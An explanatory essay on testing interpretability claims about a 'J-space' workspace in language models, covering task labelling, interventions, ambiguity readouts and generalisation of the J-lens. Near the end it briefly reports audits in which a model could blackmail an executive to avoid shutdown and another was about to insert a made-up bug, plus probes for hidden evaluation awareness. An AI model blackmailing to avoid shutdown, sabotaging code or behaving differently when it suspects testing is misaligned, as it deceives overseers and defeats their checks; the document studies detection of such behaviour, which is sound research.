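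Report tasks have a milder version of the problem. Gurnee and colleagues expected the J-lens vectors to be related to verbal report before they ran any experiment, because of how the lens is built. If report tasks are affected partly because of this construction, and automatic tasks are unaffected by definition, then tasks that use the latent fact without stating it provide most of the real test.

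### Where the distinction comes from

Psychologists faced the same problem, and a classic experiment on automaticity avoids it. Walter Schneider and Richard Shiffrin (1977), in *Controlled and Automatic Human Information Processing*, had people memorise a few characters and then look for them in a rapid series of displays. In the consistent condition, these targets never served as distractors. In the varied condition, a target on one trial could be a distractor on the next. With practice in the consistent condition, the number of characters people had to look for eventually made almost no difference, while in the varied condition extra characters continued to make the search harder.

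The experimenters chose the training schedule and separately measured whether extra characters made the search harder. Consistent practice might not have removed this effect, so finding that it did was informative.

Researchers could apply this design to language models quite directly by fine-tuning a model on an invented operation. The mapping would stay the same throughout training for one group of items and change for another. Researchers would test a J-space swap at intervals, and the predicted result is that the swap loses its effect on the items with the constant mapping. The test would also be useful to auditors, because Gurnee and colleagues warn that a misaligned behaviour might bypass the J-space if training reinforces it enough to make it a fixed circuit.

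The idea of access comes from Ned Block's *On a Confusion about a Function of Consciousness* (1995), which separated subjective experience from access consciousness, the availability of information for reasoning, control of action and report. He worried that neuroscientists who relied on verbal report were studying access while claiming to study experience. Gurnee and colleagues borrow only the functional notion and take no position on experience. It matters for labelling that access means availability. A person can have access to a fact without reporting or using it, so the absence of a report doesn't show that access is absent.

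*No-Report Paradigms* (Naotsugu Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2015) reviews experiments that consciousness researchers designed to separate a process from the act of reporting it. When each eye sees a different image, for example, a viewer's perception switches between the two. Researchers can ask the viewer to press a button at each switch, or infer the switches from reflexive eye movements and pupil size. Some of the frontal brain activity that accompanies the button presses largely disappears when viewers don't have to report, which suggests it had more to do with reporting than with seeing.

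A language model outputs only text, so it has no equivalent of an eye movement. But text can depend on a latent fact without stating it. Examples are the language of a continuation, the position of a line break and the spelling of "colour". In a no-report task, the model still produces text, but researchers score it on a property like these rather than on a statement of the fact.

Researchers can also read the model's internal state before it produces any output. The J-lens is poorly suited to separating access from report, though, because it finds content by looking for what tends to make the model say something. A probe built from contrasting examples doesn't have this limitation.

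### What the invited commentators made of the evidence

Anthropic invited three responses to the paper and published them together as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). Two of the contributors, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, helped develop the theory that information is conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised systems at once. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026), their own copy of their response, they say the selectivity results parallel the division of labour between conscious and unconscious processing in people. They are particularly impressed that a line's character count enters the J-space only when a question requires it.

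One of the proposed tests that would help decide which tasks count as automatic uses sequences such as AAAAB, which people see or hear. The final B is surprising after four As, but not to someone who has noticed that every sequence ends this way. According to Dehaene and Naccache, people can register the local surprise of the B even in sleep or coma, but learning the overall pattern requires consciousness. An experimenter can therefore label each prediction local or global from the sequence alone.

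Dehaene and Naccache also suggested an analogue of trace conditioning, in which an animal or person learns that one stimulus predicts another. This learning can happen without conscious access when the two stimuli overlap in time, but not when a gap of a second or two separates them. Jack Lindsey, who supervised the work at Anthropic, responded with a version for Claude in which the first word of a sequence determines the last. For example, "violin" at the start always means "river" at the end, with a varying number of distractor words in between. Dehaene and Naccache describe preliminary results in which ablating the J-space impaired completion across longer gaps but not when the two words were adjacent.

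The length of the gap is a good label because nobody has to judge it. It is less clear whether the human prediction should apply to a transformer. People have to hold the first stimulus in mind across the gap, while a transformer can retrieve it directly through attention. Both the commentators and Gurnee and colleagues discuss this difference. A longer gap also makes the task harder, so a test of whether the gap itself matters would ideally use short-gap and long-gap sequences that the intact model completes equally well. It would also ablate random directions for comparison.

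Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study the possibility of consciousness in AI systems, find strong evidence that some of the model's representations are available for report and flexible use. They say the tasks affected by the swaps "plausibly require flexible internal reasoning". This is a judgement that the experiments did not test separately.

Gurnee and colleagues also raise two doubts that affect the labels. First, the J-space is only an approximation, so a task could depend on whatever workspace the model actually has and still survive an intervention on the J-space, as the Tchaikovsky question did. Second, the accessible representations may not form a single system. Some might be accessible because they are useful for arithmetic and others because they are useful for creative writing, through separate mechanisms. "Access task" would then cover several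 kinds of dependence, and a label that predicted the results well for languages might predict them badly for arithmetic. Gurnee and colleagues say they have not identified how content enters the J-space, so this possibility remains open.

The remaining response is from Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind. He is persuaded that models keep intermediate results in something like a working memory, but offers no strong opinion on whether it resembles a global workspace. The workspace hypothesis seemed to him to make useful predictions, though he cautions that it is easy to read too much into analysis done after the results are known.

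Of the fourteen tasks in the battery, Gurnee and colleagues describe those that survived as solvable by shallow classification, comparison or factual recall, and those that failed as requiring recall or free-form generation based on inferred content. Recall appears in both descriptions, so someone who had only these could not have predicted that MMLU would survive and trivia questions would fail.

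### Labelling from the prompt

Researchers can't label tasks using Gurnee and colleagues' suggestion that the J-space passes intermediate results to whichever operation the prompt specifies, because a prompt doesn't show what the model passes on internally. Gurnee and colleagues say they can't predict in advance whether an arbitrary computation will use the J-space, and that they chose tasks for which the distinction seemed clear.

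The label has to come from the prompt, which the definitions of report, access and automatic tasks allow. A rater first writes down the latent fact. If a correct answer states that fact, the task is a report task. If it doesn't, but the prompt asks for an operation that takes the fact as input, the task is an access task. If neither is true but a good response still depends on the fact, the task is automatic, regardless of how easy it feels.

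A strict rater applying the rule might count an instruction to continue a passage with the same line width as a request to use the latent fact, because the instruction mentions the width. Asking only for a continuation would avoid this problem, provided that the model still kept to the width.

At least two people should label every prompt separately, without having seen any readouts or intervention results. The method's developers shouldn't be among them, because they will remember which prompts worked in pilot runs. A language model could also label prompts, but if it was trained on the published paper, the results may influence its labels.

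Raw agreement between raters can mislead, because two people who label at random will often agree. A common correction is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected by chance. If two raters agree on 36 of 40 prompts and each labels 20 of the 40 automatic, then p_o is 0.9, p_e is 0.5 and κ is 0.8. Researchers should put the four disputed prompts in a borderline group before running the intervention. If they settle the disputes afterwards, the results can influence the labels.

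Blind labels also let researchers calculate how likely a match is by chance. The language experiment had four kinds of task, two of which followed the swap. There are six ways to choose two tasks out of four, so someone labelling two at random would match the results perfectly one time in six. Using eight passages doesn't change these odds, because each label applies to a kind of task. With twelve kinds of task, six of each label, a random labeller would succeed one time in 924. Researchers therefore need more kinds of task to test whether the labels predict the results.

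### Matching the tasks

Even if the results matched the labels perfectly, another difference between the tasks could explain them. Report tasks tend to have shorter answers than continuation tasks, so an intervention that affects only short answers would produce the same pattern. Researchers therefore need to match the tasks on answer length and anything else that could plausibly affect the result.

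The tasks should all depend on the same latent fact and preferably use the same passage. If one task is to report a passage's language and another is to continue a passage in a way that depends on its line length, a difference in results could come from either the kind of task or the kind of fact.

Even if the intact model is equally accurate on two tasks, a swap may change its answer more easily on one than on the other. Let m be the gap between the model's score for its original answer and its score for the answer the swap should produce. The swap changes the answer only if it reduces this gap by more than m. Suppose it reduces the gap by 4 on both tasks, but m is 2 for the report and 6 for the continuation. The report will change and the continuation won't, even though the swap reduced the gap equally on both. Researchers should therefore match tasks on m as well as on accuracy, or compare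 the shifts directly instead of counting changed answers.

Answer length matters because a model's output becomes part of its input. If a swap affects only the first word of a long continuation, the model may return to Spanish by the second word, and a grader who judges the whole text will record no effect. Scoring only one word in every task avoids this.

The number of possible answers determines how much a damaged model can gain by guessing. Suppose an ablation destroys the necessary information on half the questions, and the model guesses evenly among the available options on those. Starting from perfect accuracy, it would fall to about 50% on open questions, 62.5% with four options and 75% on yes/no questions. With k options, the formula (accuracy − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k) corrects for guessing and gives 50% in each case. A list of options also helps a model that retains partial information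 about the answer, and the formula does not correct for this, so it is better to use the same number of options throughout. For yes/no questions, the right answer should also be "no" half the time, since otherwise a model that always says "yes" could look unharmed.

Three prompts that could follow the same Spanish passage illustrate how this might work.

| Prompt | Label | Answer before the swap | Answer if the swap works |
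|---|---|---|---|
| Is the passage in Spanish or French? | Report | Spanish | French |
| Does the word for "hello" in the passage's language begin with H or B? | Access, without report | H | B |
| Is the next word of the passage "casa" or "maison"? | Automatic | casa | maison |

Each prompt has two options and a one-word answer that depends on the same latent fact. "Casa" and "maison" both mean "house", so the choice between them can't be based on meaning. Since mentioning a concept tends to bring it into the J-space, all three prompts should begin with the same sentence, saying that some passages are in Spanish and others in French. The researchers would still have to choose passages for which m is similar across the three prompts.

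Matching the prompts' format turns continuation into a question, which makes it less automatic, though perhaps only slightly. In the paired-question experiment by Gurnee and colleagues, labels such as "adjective" rarely appeared in the readout when the model was asked for the next word, so a question does not by itself bring in the latent fact. Running the ordinary continuation alongside the matched version would show whether the change of format matters.

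### A borderline case: one-step factual recall

The prompt "The capital of France is" is hard to label as automatic or flexible. It seems automatic because a person who knows the answer gives it without effort, and Gurnee and colleagues list one-step factual recall among the tasks they found to be independent of the J-space. But when they swapped "France" for "China" in this prompt, the model named China's capital, and similar swaps succeeded on most country trials. Under the operational definition, the swap makes the task flexible. Ablation results for recall tasks are mixed, so they don't settle which label is right either.

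The swap and the ablation can give conflicting results because they test different things. A successful swap shows that the model will use the content of the J-space if someone changes it. An ablation shows whether the model can do the task without that content, which it might do by using a copy elsewhere.

The first step of the rule based on the prompt is to write down the latent fact, but here there is no obvious one. The prompt contains "France", the answer is "Paris", and the model doesn't have to infer anything in between. "France" can't be the latent fact because it is already in the prompt. If "Paris" counts as the latent fact, this is a report task, but so is almost every question with a short factual answer.

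One-step recall is hard to label because it seems to combine both kinds of processing. Nanda describes how a model completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". At the word "Jordan", the model looks up much of its stored information about him, including basketball and Chicago, before the text has mentioned sport. It later picks out the fact that the sentence requires. The lookup seems automatic because it happens whatever comes next, but the selection depends on the rest of the prompt, so neither label is quite right.

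It is best to class such prompts as borderline before the test and report their results separately, so that they count neither as successes for the theory if they survive nor as exceptions if they fail. Another option is to rewrite them so that they imply a fact without stating it, as the sentence about croissants and the Louvre implies France. Asking for the country is then a report task, asking for its capital is an access task without report, and continuing the story is an automatic task.

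### What a double dissociation would add

Matching rules out some alternative explanations but not all, because researchers can match only on the differences they have thought of. Neuropsychologists can rule out more with a double dissociation, a pair of findings that show opposite patterns of impairment. If damage to one brain area impairs reading but not face recognition, reading might simply be the more fragile ability. But if damage to another area impairs face recognition but not reading, fragility can't explain both results.

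The swap experiments show a change in report without a change in continuation, but not the reverse. We would see the same result if both tasks used the same content and report was more easily disturbed. Suppose report changes once an intervention has altered 30% of that content, and continuation changes only after 80%. Any intervention that alters between 30% and 80% will change report alone. But no intervention on the shared content could change continuation alone, because altering enough to change continuation would also change report.

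The missing half would be an intervention that changes the language of the continuation while the model still reports "Spanish". The natural place to intervene is outside the J-space. In a separate experiment, Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and name it. They split each concept's vector into a part inside the J-space and a remainder, which carried about 93% of the variance. Swapping the J-space part brought the new item into the model's five most likely answers on 59% of trials, while swapping the remainder did so on 5%. The remainder therefore has little influence on this kind of report. Nobody appears to have tested whether replacing the "Spanish" remainder with the "French" one would make a model continue a Spanish passage in French.

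If it did, "automatic" would mean that a task responds to changes outside the J-space, not only that an intervention had no effect on it. This prediction could fail for each new task. The result would show only that report and continuation can each change without the other. It would not show that the accessible representations form a single workspace, which is the further claim that Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long doubt.

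Such an experiment would need two precautions. The first is to hold the relevant J-lens coordinates at their ordinary values throughout. Otherwise, later layers might respond to the altered remainder by writing "French" into the J-space, which would change the report as well. The researchers took this precaution in the naming experiment, and the remaining 5% effect disappeared. The second is to check that the continuation is fluent French. Changing most of a concept's representation could easily damage the model's writing in general, so a garbled continuation would be evidence of damage rather than of a second route.

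## What can ambiguous prompts show?

The tasks so far have a known right answer. An ambiguous sentence may not. For example, "Jeg har en bil" could be Danish or Norwegian, so a readout has to predict which language the model will name.

To predict how a model will interpret an ambiguous prompt, a readout must contain information about the model as well as the sentence. The model's interpretation isn't random, because it computes the same internal states each time it processes the same prompt, apart from tiny rounding differences. Someone who knew the model's usual interpretations well enough could therefore often guess the answer without a readout. A useful test needs a set of prompts across which the model's interpretation varies, and the readout must predict it more accurately than a guess based on the model's usual interpretations.

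### Blending two countries

Several of Gurnee and colleagues' measurements suggested that the J-space starts to carry meaningful content about a third of the way through the model, but all of them used the J-lens, so the boundary might have been an artefact of the lens. They blended country names to see whether anything changed at that depth when they measured it another way. They drew on global workspace theory in looking for "ignition", in which the brain suddenly amplifies one interpretation of a stimulus in an all-or-none way.

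Each token enters a transformer as a fixed vector called its embedding. For two countries A and B, the researchers replaced the embedding of the country name with

(1 − α) e_B + α e_A

and moved the weight α from 0 to 1. With sixteen pairs of countries and forty sentences, this gave 640 combinations. At every layer, they recorded the state at the position of the blended name. If we write h(α) for this state, their measure, the projection share, is its position along the straight line from the pure-B state to the pure-A state:

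s(α) = (h(α) − h(0)) · (h(1) − h(0)) / ‖h(1) − h(0)‖²

The share is 0 for pure B and 1 for pure A, and calculating it doesn't require the J-lens. If a layer only passed on the mixture, the share would equal α.

The early layers come close to doing this. From about layer 38, with the model's depth scaled from 0 to 100, the share instead stays near 0 or 1 and jumps between them at a threshold value of α. The threshold varies from trial to trial, so the researchers aligned the trials by threshold before plotting them together. Otherwise, hundreds of steep jumps at slightly different places would have averaged out to a gentle slope. They examined 25 evenly spaced layers, about four points apart on this scale, so we know the depth of the change only to within a few points.

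They also measured the transition width, how far α must move for the share to rise from 10% to 90%. A layer that passed on the mixture unchanged would have a width of 0.8. The width fell steeply between about layers 21 and 42, so the change builds up over a fifth of the model's depth and is largely complete soon after layer 38. When they separated the J-space part of the state from the rest, that part had the narrower transition and reached its minimum width earlier.

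The J-lens readout changed at a similar depth. After the first few layers, it showed country names for unblended inputs but not for ambiguous ones. By layer 38, it showed one of the two names even for the most ambiguous blend.

### How far does the model commit?

These results are good evidence that something changes in the model near the start of the J-space's working range, whether or not one looks with the J-lens. It is less clear that the change amounts to choosing an interpretation.

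For each pair of countries, Gurnee and colleagues found the α at which the input was most ambiguous on average and examined the distribution of projection shares there. In early layers, the shares clustered around 0.5. Halfway through the model, the share for the J-space part of the state was near 0 or 1 on most trials, while the share for the rest of the state was still near 0.5 on many of them. Most of the variance lies outside the J-space, so much of the state was still undecided on those trials. By the middle of the J-space's working range, the shares for both parts had split into two groups.

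The split into two groups adds little further evidence for commitment, because it follows almost automatically from the steep transitions. As an invented example, suppose that each trial's transition spans a range of 0.1 in α, centered on its threshold, and that the thresholds are spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.7. At α = 0.5, only the quarter of trials with thresholds between 0.45 and 0.55 would be partway through, and the rest would be near one end or the other.

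The comparison with the brain is also inexact. Dehaene and Naccache describe experiments in which the same stimulus, shown at the threshold of awareness, sometimes produces the full brain response and sometimes doesn't. A model given the same blend in the same sentence will respond the same way every time. Its responses fall into two groups because the sentences and pairs of countries differ, so the context may systematically determine which group each response falls into.

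Dehaene and Naccache had asked for a test that varies the strength of a stimulus, such as the contrast of an image, to see whether it enters the J-space suddenly. The blending experiment varies which of two countries the input resembles, while keeping their total weight at 1. It therefore tests how the model selects between contents more than whether weak content gets in at all. Dehaene and Naccache welcome the result but still list ignition among the things not yet fully demonstrated.

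A more ordinary mechanism could also produce the jump. During training, a model only receives the embeddings of real tokens, so it might learn to treat anything close to "France" as "France". It would then treat a blend of two countries as the nearer one. Gurnee and colleagues cite Janiak and colleagues, who found that middle-layer states stay stable over a range of blended inputs and then change sharply. This pattern fits a general tendency to map unfamiliar inputs to familiar ones as well as it fits a workspace selecting its contents.

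The J-space can hold two concepts at once, so a lack of room doesn't seem to explain the jump. In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits and farm animals while it copied an unrelated sentence. When words for one topic were among the top ten in the readout at a token, words for the other were too 46% of the time, compared with 53% in a control where the two topics couldn't affect each other. So an ordinary ambiguous sentence might well put both of its readings in the J-space.

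### From internal state to answer

The blending results describe the model's internal states, not its answers. To connect the two, researchers could give the model a sentence containing a blend of France and Spain, then ask for the capital of the country in the sentence. If the share at the blended name is near the France end, the model should answer "Paris".

The model's answer might be based on one country even if its internal choice at the country name sharply favors the other. When the early layers at a later token attend to the country name, they retrieve what the early layers computed there, which is still a mixture of the two countries. The model could then choose between the countries again at the later token, and might choose differently. If the answers do agree with the share, swapping the "France" and "Spain" coordinates could show whether the answers depend on it.

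Ordinary ambiguous words raise a different problem about where to read the model's state. A language model reads from left to right, so its state at "bat" is the same in "She found the bat in the garage with a broken wing" and "She found the bat in the garage with a cracked handle". A readout at that token can show the model's initial guess but not a choice that depends on the ending. For a sentence that ends at "garage", the researchers could read the state at the full stop and then ask, "Does it have wings or a handle?" They would have to vary the order of the two options, since a model may favour whichever comes first or last.

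The J-lens isn't well suited to this case because it has one vector for "bat", whether the word means the animal or the baseball bat. The researchers would have to look for related words such as "animal" or "baseball", and decide before seeing the results which words count as evidence for each reading. "Danish" and "Norwegian" are easier because they are different words with separate vectors.

### Instructions that fit two rules

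An instruction can be ambiguous even if every word in it is clear. *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa and colleagues, 2022) introduces AmbiBench, a benchmark of such instructions. The paper distinguishes this task ambiguity from ambiguity in the input, as when a nurse hands a doctor "her phone" and the task is to say whose phone it is.

In AmbiBench, a participant sees sentences labelled X or Y and has to label a new one. Suppose "The researcher is in the museum" has the label X and "The bear is in the meadow" has the label Y. The label might depend on whether the subject is human or on whether the location is indoors. For "The researcher is in the meadow", the first rule gives X and the second gives Y, so the answer shows which rule the participant followed.

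Tamkin and colleagues wanted to know whether people and models could find the intended rule. When the instruction didn't state the rule and there were only two labelled examples, people and many of the models were right about half the time. It is hard to tell from this accuracy how they chose their answers. On sentences where the rules disagree, a participant who always goes by location will score 50% if location is the intended rule half the time, and so will one who guesses.

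People did much better when the intended rule was whether the sentence contained a negation, getting every answer right without being told the rule. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that negation may stand out to people. If so, the perfect score reflects a preference that happened to match the intended rule. The same preference would lead to mistakes when the intended rule was whether the sentence contained a proper noun and the two rules gave different answers.

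An interpretability test can use the same sentences without an intended rule. The researchers would record which rule the model's answer follows and test whether a readout taken before the answer predicted it. They would also need to state each rule in separate prompts, to check that the model can apply both. Most of the models that Tamkin and colleagues tested in 2022 did poorly even when the instruction gave the rule, so their answers to the ambiguous version are weak evidence of how they interpreted it. The exceptions were the largest models trained on human feedback, which came close to human accuracy.

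The benchmark also lets researchers vary ambiguity gradually, using text that someone could actually type. Tamkin and colleagues gave participants up to twenty labelled examples and compared them with an ideal learner, which guesses until the examples leave only one possible rule, then always answers correctly. Researchers could take a readout after each example to see whether the model's apparent choice becomes stable when only one rule remains, or whether it settled on a rule earlier and then had to change it.

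### Noticing ambiguity is different from resolving it

Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*, found that a probe could detect ambiguous questions from very few of a model's neurons, sometimes only one, and that the probes also worked on other datasets. Changing the activity of these neurons shifted models from answering the question directly to declining to answer.

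This is causal evidence about whether a model treats a question as answerable, but not about which reading it uses when it answers. A probe might detect perfectly that "Jeg har en bil" is ambiguous without showing whether the answer will be "Danish" or "Norwegian". A J-lens readout could likewise predict "Danish" without showing that the model had detected the ambiguity.

Often the answer gives no sign of the alternative either. In *Where do LLMs Encode the Knowledge to Assess the Ambiguity?*, Park and Kim (2025) describe how models tend to give a single biased answer to questions that have several correct ones. They propose detecting such questions from an intermediate layer.

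Mixed answers also don't prove that the prompt was ambiguous. In *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values*, Lee, Yoon and Lee (2026) point out that uncertainty measured from a model's output often doesn't show whether the input was ambiguous or the model lacked knowledge. A model that can't tell Danish from Norwegian will also give mixed answers. Researchers can check for this with sentences that are clearly Danish or clearly Norwegian. If the model confuses those too, its answer to the ambiguous sentence isn't a choice between two readings it can tell apart.

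### Scoring without a right answer

The bias that Park and Kim describe makes it easy to overrate a readout. In a hypothetical example, researchers collect 100 sentences that are correct in both Danish and Norwegian, and ask a model to name the language of each. It answers "Danish" for 80 of them and "Norwegian" for 20. A readout that always contains "Danish" will match the model's answer 80% of the time, even though it contains no information about which sentences the model will call Norwegian.

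Balanced accuracy corrects for this. It is the average of two success rates, one for the trials on which the model chose Danish and one for those on which it chose Norwegian:

balanced accuracy = ½ (correct Danish predictions / 80 + correct Norwegian predictions / 20)

| Readout | Model answers "Danish" | Model answers "Norwegian" | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predicts Danish | 80 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 80% | 50% |
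| Tracks the model's choice imperfectly | 60 of 80 | 15 of 20 | 75% | 75% |

Ordinary accuracy ranks the useless readout higher. Balanced accuracy ranks the two correctly, but half of the score depends on only 20 trials. With 15 correct out of 20, a 95% confidence interval for the underlying success rate runs from about 53% to 89%. Finding more sentences that the model treats as Norwegian would help much more than adding ones it treats as Danish.

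The 100 trials also have to be different prompts. If the researchers randomly sampled 100 answers to one sentence, they might get the same 80 and 20, but the model's state before the answer would be identical each time. A fixed rule for interpreting that state would always give the same prediction, so it could never score above 50%. In that case it is better to compare the readout with the model's probabilities. Across many sentences, a stronger lead for "Danish" over "Norwegian" in the readout should go with a higher probability of answering "Danish".

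Gurnee and colleagues made a graded comparison of this kind. They asked the model to think of an item from a category and name it, and they ranked ten candidates in each of fourteen categories, once by the J-lens and once by the model's output scores. The two rankings usually agreed closely. However, they took the readout just before the answer, when the model may already be preparing to output the word.

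In a smaller set of seven prompts, the user asked the model to pick something but not reveal it yet. The word it eventually gave was already at or near the top of the readout while the model was still reading the request. This is a more demanding test because nothing in the request determines the word, but the result could still reflect habit. If a model nearly always picks "elephant" when asked for an animal, a readout that contains "elephant" after every mention of animals will seem to predict the choice. Repeating the test with differently worded requests that lead the model to pick different animals would show whether the readout follows the choice.

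### Swapping towards the other reading

A readout that passes this test predicts the model's choice, but the model may not be using what the readout found. To check this in the constructed example, the researchers could swap the "Danish" and "Norwegian" coordinates in every sentence. If the model's choice depends on them, the 80 Danish answers should become Norwegian and the 20 Norwegian answers should become Danish.

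The same imbalance can mislead here. An intervention that just makes the model say "Norwegian" will produce the predicted answer on 80 of the 100 trials. Scoring each direction separately gives 100% on the 80 trials where the model originally answered Danish and 0% on the 20 where it answered Norwegian, which again averages to 50%. Damage that makes the model fall back on its usual answer would instead change the 20 Norwegian answers to Danish and leave the other 80 unchanged.

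Answers to ambiguous prompts are also unusually easy to reverse, because the model's scores for the two answers may be almost equal and even an unrelated disturbance could change their order. Researchers therefore need to compare the swap with changes of the same size in random directions. If random changes reverse 30% of the answers and the swap reverses 35%, the result is very weak evidence. Running the swap on clearly Danish sentences is also useful, because the gap between the scores is larger there and an accidental reversal is less likely.

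The test would be more informative if the researchers also asked, in a separate run, for the capital of the country where the language is mainly spoken. To answer, the model has to use its interpretation of the sentence without naming the language. Because the model processes text from left to right, its states at the sentence's tokens are the same whichever question follows. If it chooses one interpretation at those tokens and uses it for both answers, a single readout should predict both "Danish" and "Copenhagen", and a single swap should change them to "Norwegian" and "Oslo". If the model answers "Danish" to one question and "Oslo" to the other, it probably hadn't chosen one interpretation before the question.

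## Do the findings hold on prompts unlike those the method was built on?

A readout that always predicts whether a model will call a sentence Danish or Norwegian might still be useless on a coding agent's log. Researchers would call the log out of distribution, but that term covers several kinds of change, and a method can fail on them for different reasons.

Some changes affect how well the average matrix J_ℓ stands in for the remaining layers. Suppose researchers made a second lens from prompts of some new kind K, with its own matrix J_ℓ^K. Before the model's final step, the two lenses would differ on a state h_ℓ by

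(J_ℓ^K − J_ℓ) h_ℓ

This difference could be large when prompts are much longer than the fitting samples. The original lens was fitted on 128-token samples, so it averages over effects on the current position and at most the next 127, but an agent may read a file name and need it thousands of tokens later. Chat format and language could matter too, since later layers may process a user's message or a Welsh sentence differently from most of the text in the fitting corpus.

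Other changes affect which words researchers should look for. A new topic may bring in drug names or legal terms that have no J-lens vector because they are longer than one token. A new model or language may change the language of the readout. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) uses the lens to look for words about falsehood in Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba. Its list has 15 English words and 35 Chinese ones because the lens returned both languages.

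New wording or a new operation can change what the model does. If the task is to copy the question about the animal that spins webs instead of answering it, the model may never infer "spider", in which case an empty readout would be correct.

It is best to change one feature of the prompts at a time. If researchers translate their prompts, lengthen them and put them into a chat all at once, a success supports a broad claim, but a failure gives them little idea of which change caused it.

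### What happens when the fitting data changes

Gurnee and colleagues refitted the J-lens for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on between one and a thousand samples of text. They tested each version on six sets of prompts with known intermediate words, measuring how highly the lens ranked the word and how much ablating the word's vector changed the model's output. With ten samples, the J-lens did better than the logit lens and the tuned lens, and increasing the number to a thousand improved it only modestly.

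They also tried restricting the corpus used for the average, leaving out the first few tokens of each sample, and leaving out positions followed by punctuation and other non-alphanumeric tokens. None of these versions was meaningfully better than the default.

The choice of estimator made little difference. Some versions used the median effect instead of the mean, or measured effects on the last layer or the one before it. Another version held the model's attention pattern fixed, so that a nudge could change what information moved between positions but not where it came from. Taking the mean effect on the second-to-last layer was slightly better for finding intermediate words, and fixing the attention pattern sometimes gave vectors with larger causal effects.

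This is good evidence that the lens doesn't depend on a lucky sample. It is weaker evidence about unfamiliar prompts, because the researchers changed the text they fitted the lens on but tested it on the same six sets of prompts. Every prompt in those sets has a one-word intermediate and a position chosen in advance for reading it. Lenses fitted on prose and on code might score equally well on those sets and still differ on a coding agent's log. Finding out would require testing both lenses on both kinds of text.

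*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* departs further from the original method. It builds its lens from 24 texts in which a model writes out its reasoning, each cut to 128 tokens. The result with ten samples suggests that 24 may be enough, but those ten came from broad text resembling training data, so we can't infer that 24 samples of a single genre will do as well.

Gurnee and colleagues applied their lens to text far from its fitting data. They used it on twelve conversations, of roughly one to eight thousand tokens, in which the assistant gradually drifts away from its usual character. "Disclaimer" and "fictional" often ranked highly at the start of the assistant's turns, but not in conversations where the system prompt simply identified it as Claude. The lens also gave a coherent series of words for a protein sequence and for a face drawn in keyboard characters, where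 the logit lens gave mostly noise. These results show that the lens can work on such text, but it is much harder to say how often it misses something there, because we have no independent list of what the model was representing.

### When the same label means different things

Interpretations of neurons have failed to hold on new data before. In 2021, Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues described what they called an interpretability illusion in BERT, an early language model from Google. A common way to interpret a neuron is to collect the sentences that activate it most strongly and look for what they have in common. When the researchers did this with several collections of text, the same neuron could seem to have a clear but different meaning in each. They attributed this partly to each collection covering only a narrow slice of possible English. Someone using a single collection would have had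 no reason to doubt the meaning they found.

The J-lens avoids part of this problem because each vector gets its label from a vocabulary token, not from a set of examples. But researchers still have to decide what the word means in context. In Gurnee and colleagues' audits, "fake" appeared when Sonnet 4.5 read an invented scenario in which it could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. It also appeared when Opus 4.5 read fabricated search results, which it seems to have taken for an attempt to manipulate it, and when Opus 4.6 was about to insert a made-up bug into a codebase. An auditor who had seen only the blackmail scenario might treat "fake" as a sign of evaluation awareness, the model's recognition that it is being tested. If they read the codebase transcript the same way, they would mistake the model's own deception for suspicion about the user.

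Methods that look more principled can also generalise worse. In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported on probes built from sparse autoencoders, which re-express an internal state as a small number of active features. In detecting harmful requests, a probe with about twenty features did well on new examples from the same source as its training data but distinctly worse on data from elsewhere. An ordinary linear probe, which could use the whole state, did almost perfectly on both. This is surprising because one might hope that limiting a probe to a few meaningful features would make it less likely to learn quirks of its training data.

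A probe can score well without measuring what researchers care about. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that probes on six models could separate evaluation prompts from deployment prompts, with a peak AUC above 0.70. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the correlation between the probes' scores and a judge's scores for individual prompts stayed below 0.19. A probe may detect only the style of an evaluation dataset, in which case it will fail on a dataset with a different style.

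### One lens on four sets of prompts

To test whether a method detects recognition, researchers need to know which prompts the model recognised as tests, and the source of a prompt doesn't tell them. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained a model to flag those prompts itself. A model organism is a model given a known property so that researchers can study it. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on fictional documents about models that put the sign § in their answers whenever they believe someone is evaluating them. They then trained it not to discuss evaluations or the sign in its reasoning.

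They made the J-lens from the original model, which had never learned what the sign meant, and used it to read the trained model's state before the sign appeared. For each prompt, they added up the probabilities the lens gave to a list of words, then averaged the totals over a range of middle layers. They took this range from Gurnee and colleagues' work, so they could not have tuned it to their own results.

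One version used Gurnee and colleagues' evaluation words, "fictional" and "simulation", and subtracted the score of 100 unrelated words such as "bicycle". An extended version used 46 words, including "benchmark" and "exam", and subtracted the score of 23 words associated with ordinary use, such as "customer". The table shows how well each version predicted the sign from the model's state just before it began to reason.

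| Prompt set | AUC, original list | AUC, extended list |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat: real conversations with a chatbot | 0.676 | 0.821 |
| BBH: reasoning problems | 0.542 | 0.777 |
| EvalAwareBench: harmful requests, most with cues that suggest a test | 0.519 | 0.657 |
| Triggers: harmful tasks edited to hint at a test | 0.446 | 0.516 |
| Median | 0.531 | 0.717 |

With the extended list, the lens did well on WildChat but no better than chance on Triggers. The median doesn't show this difference. A team that had tested the lens only on WildChat would have reported a promising detector, and an auditor who doesn't know which of the four sets a new transcript resembles can't tell which score to expect.

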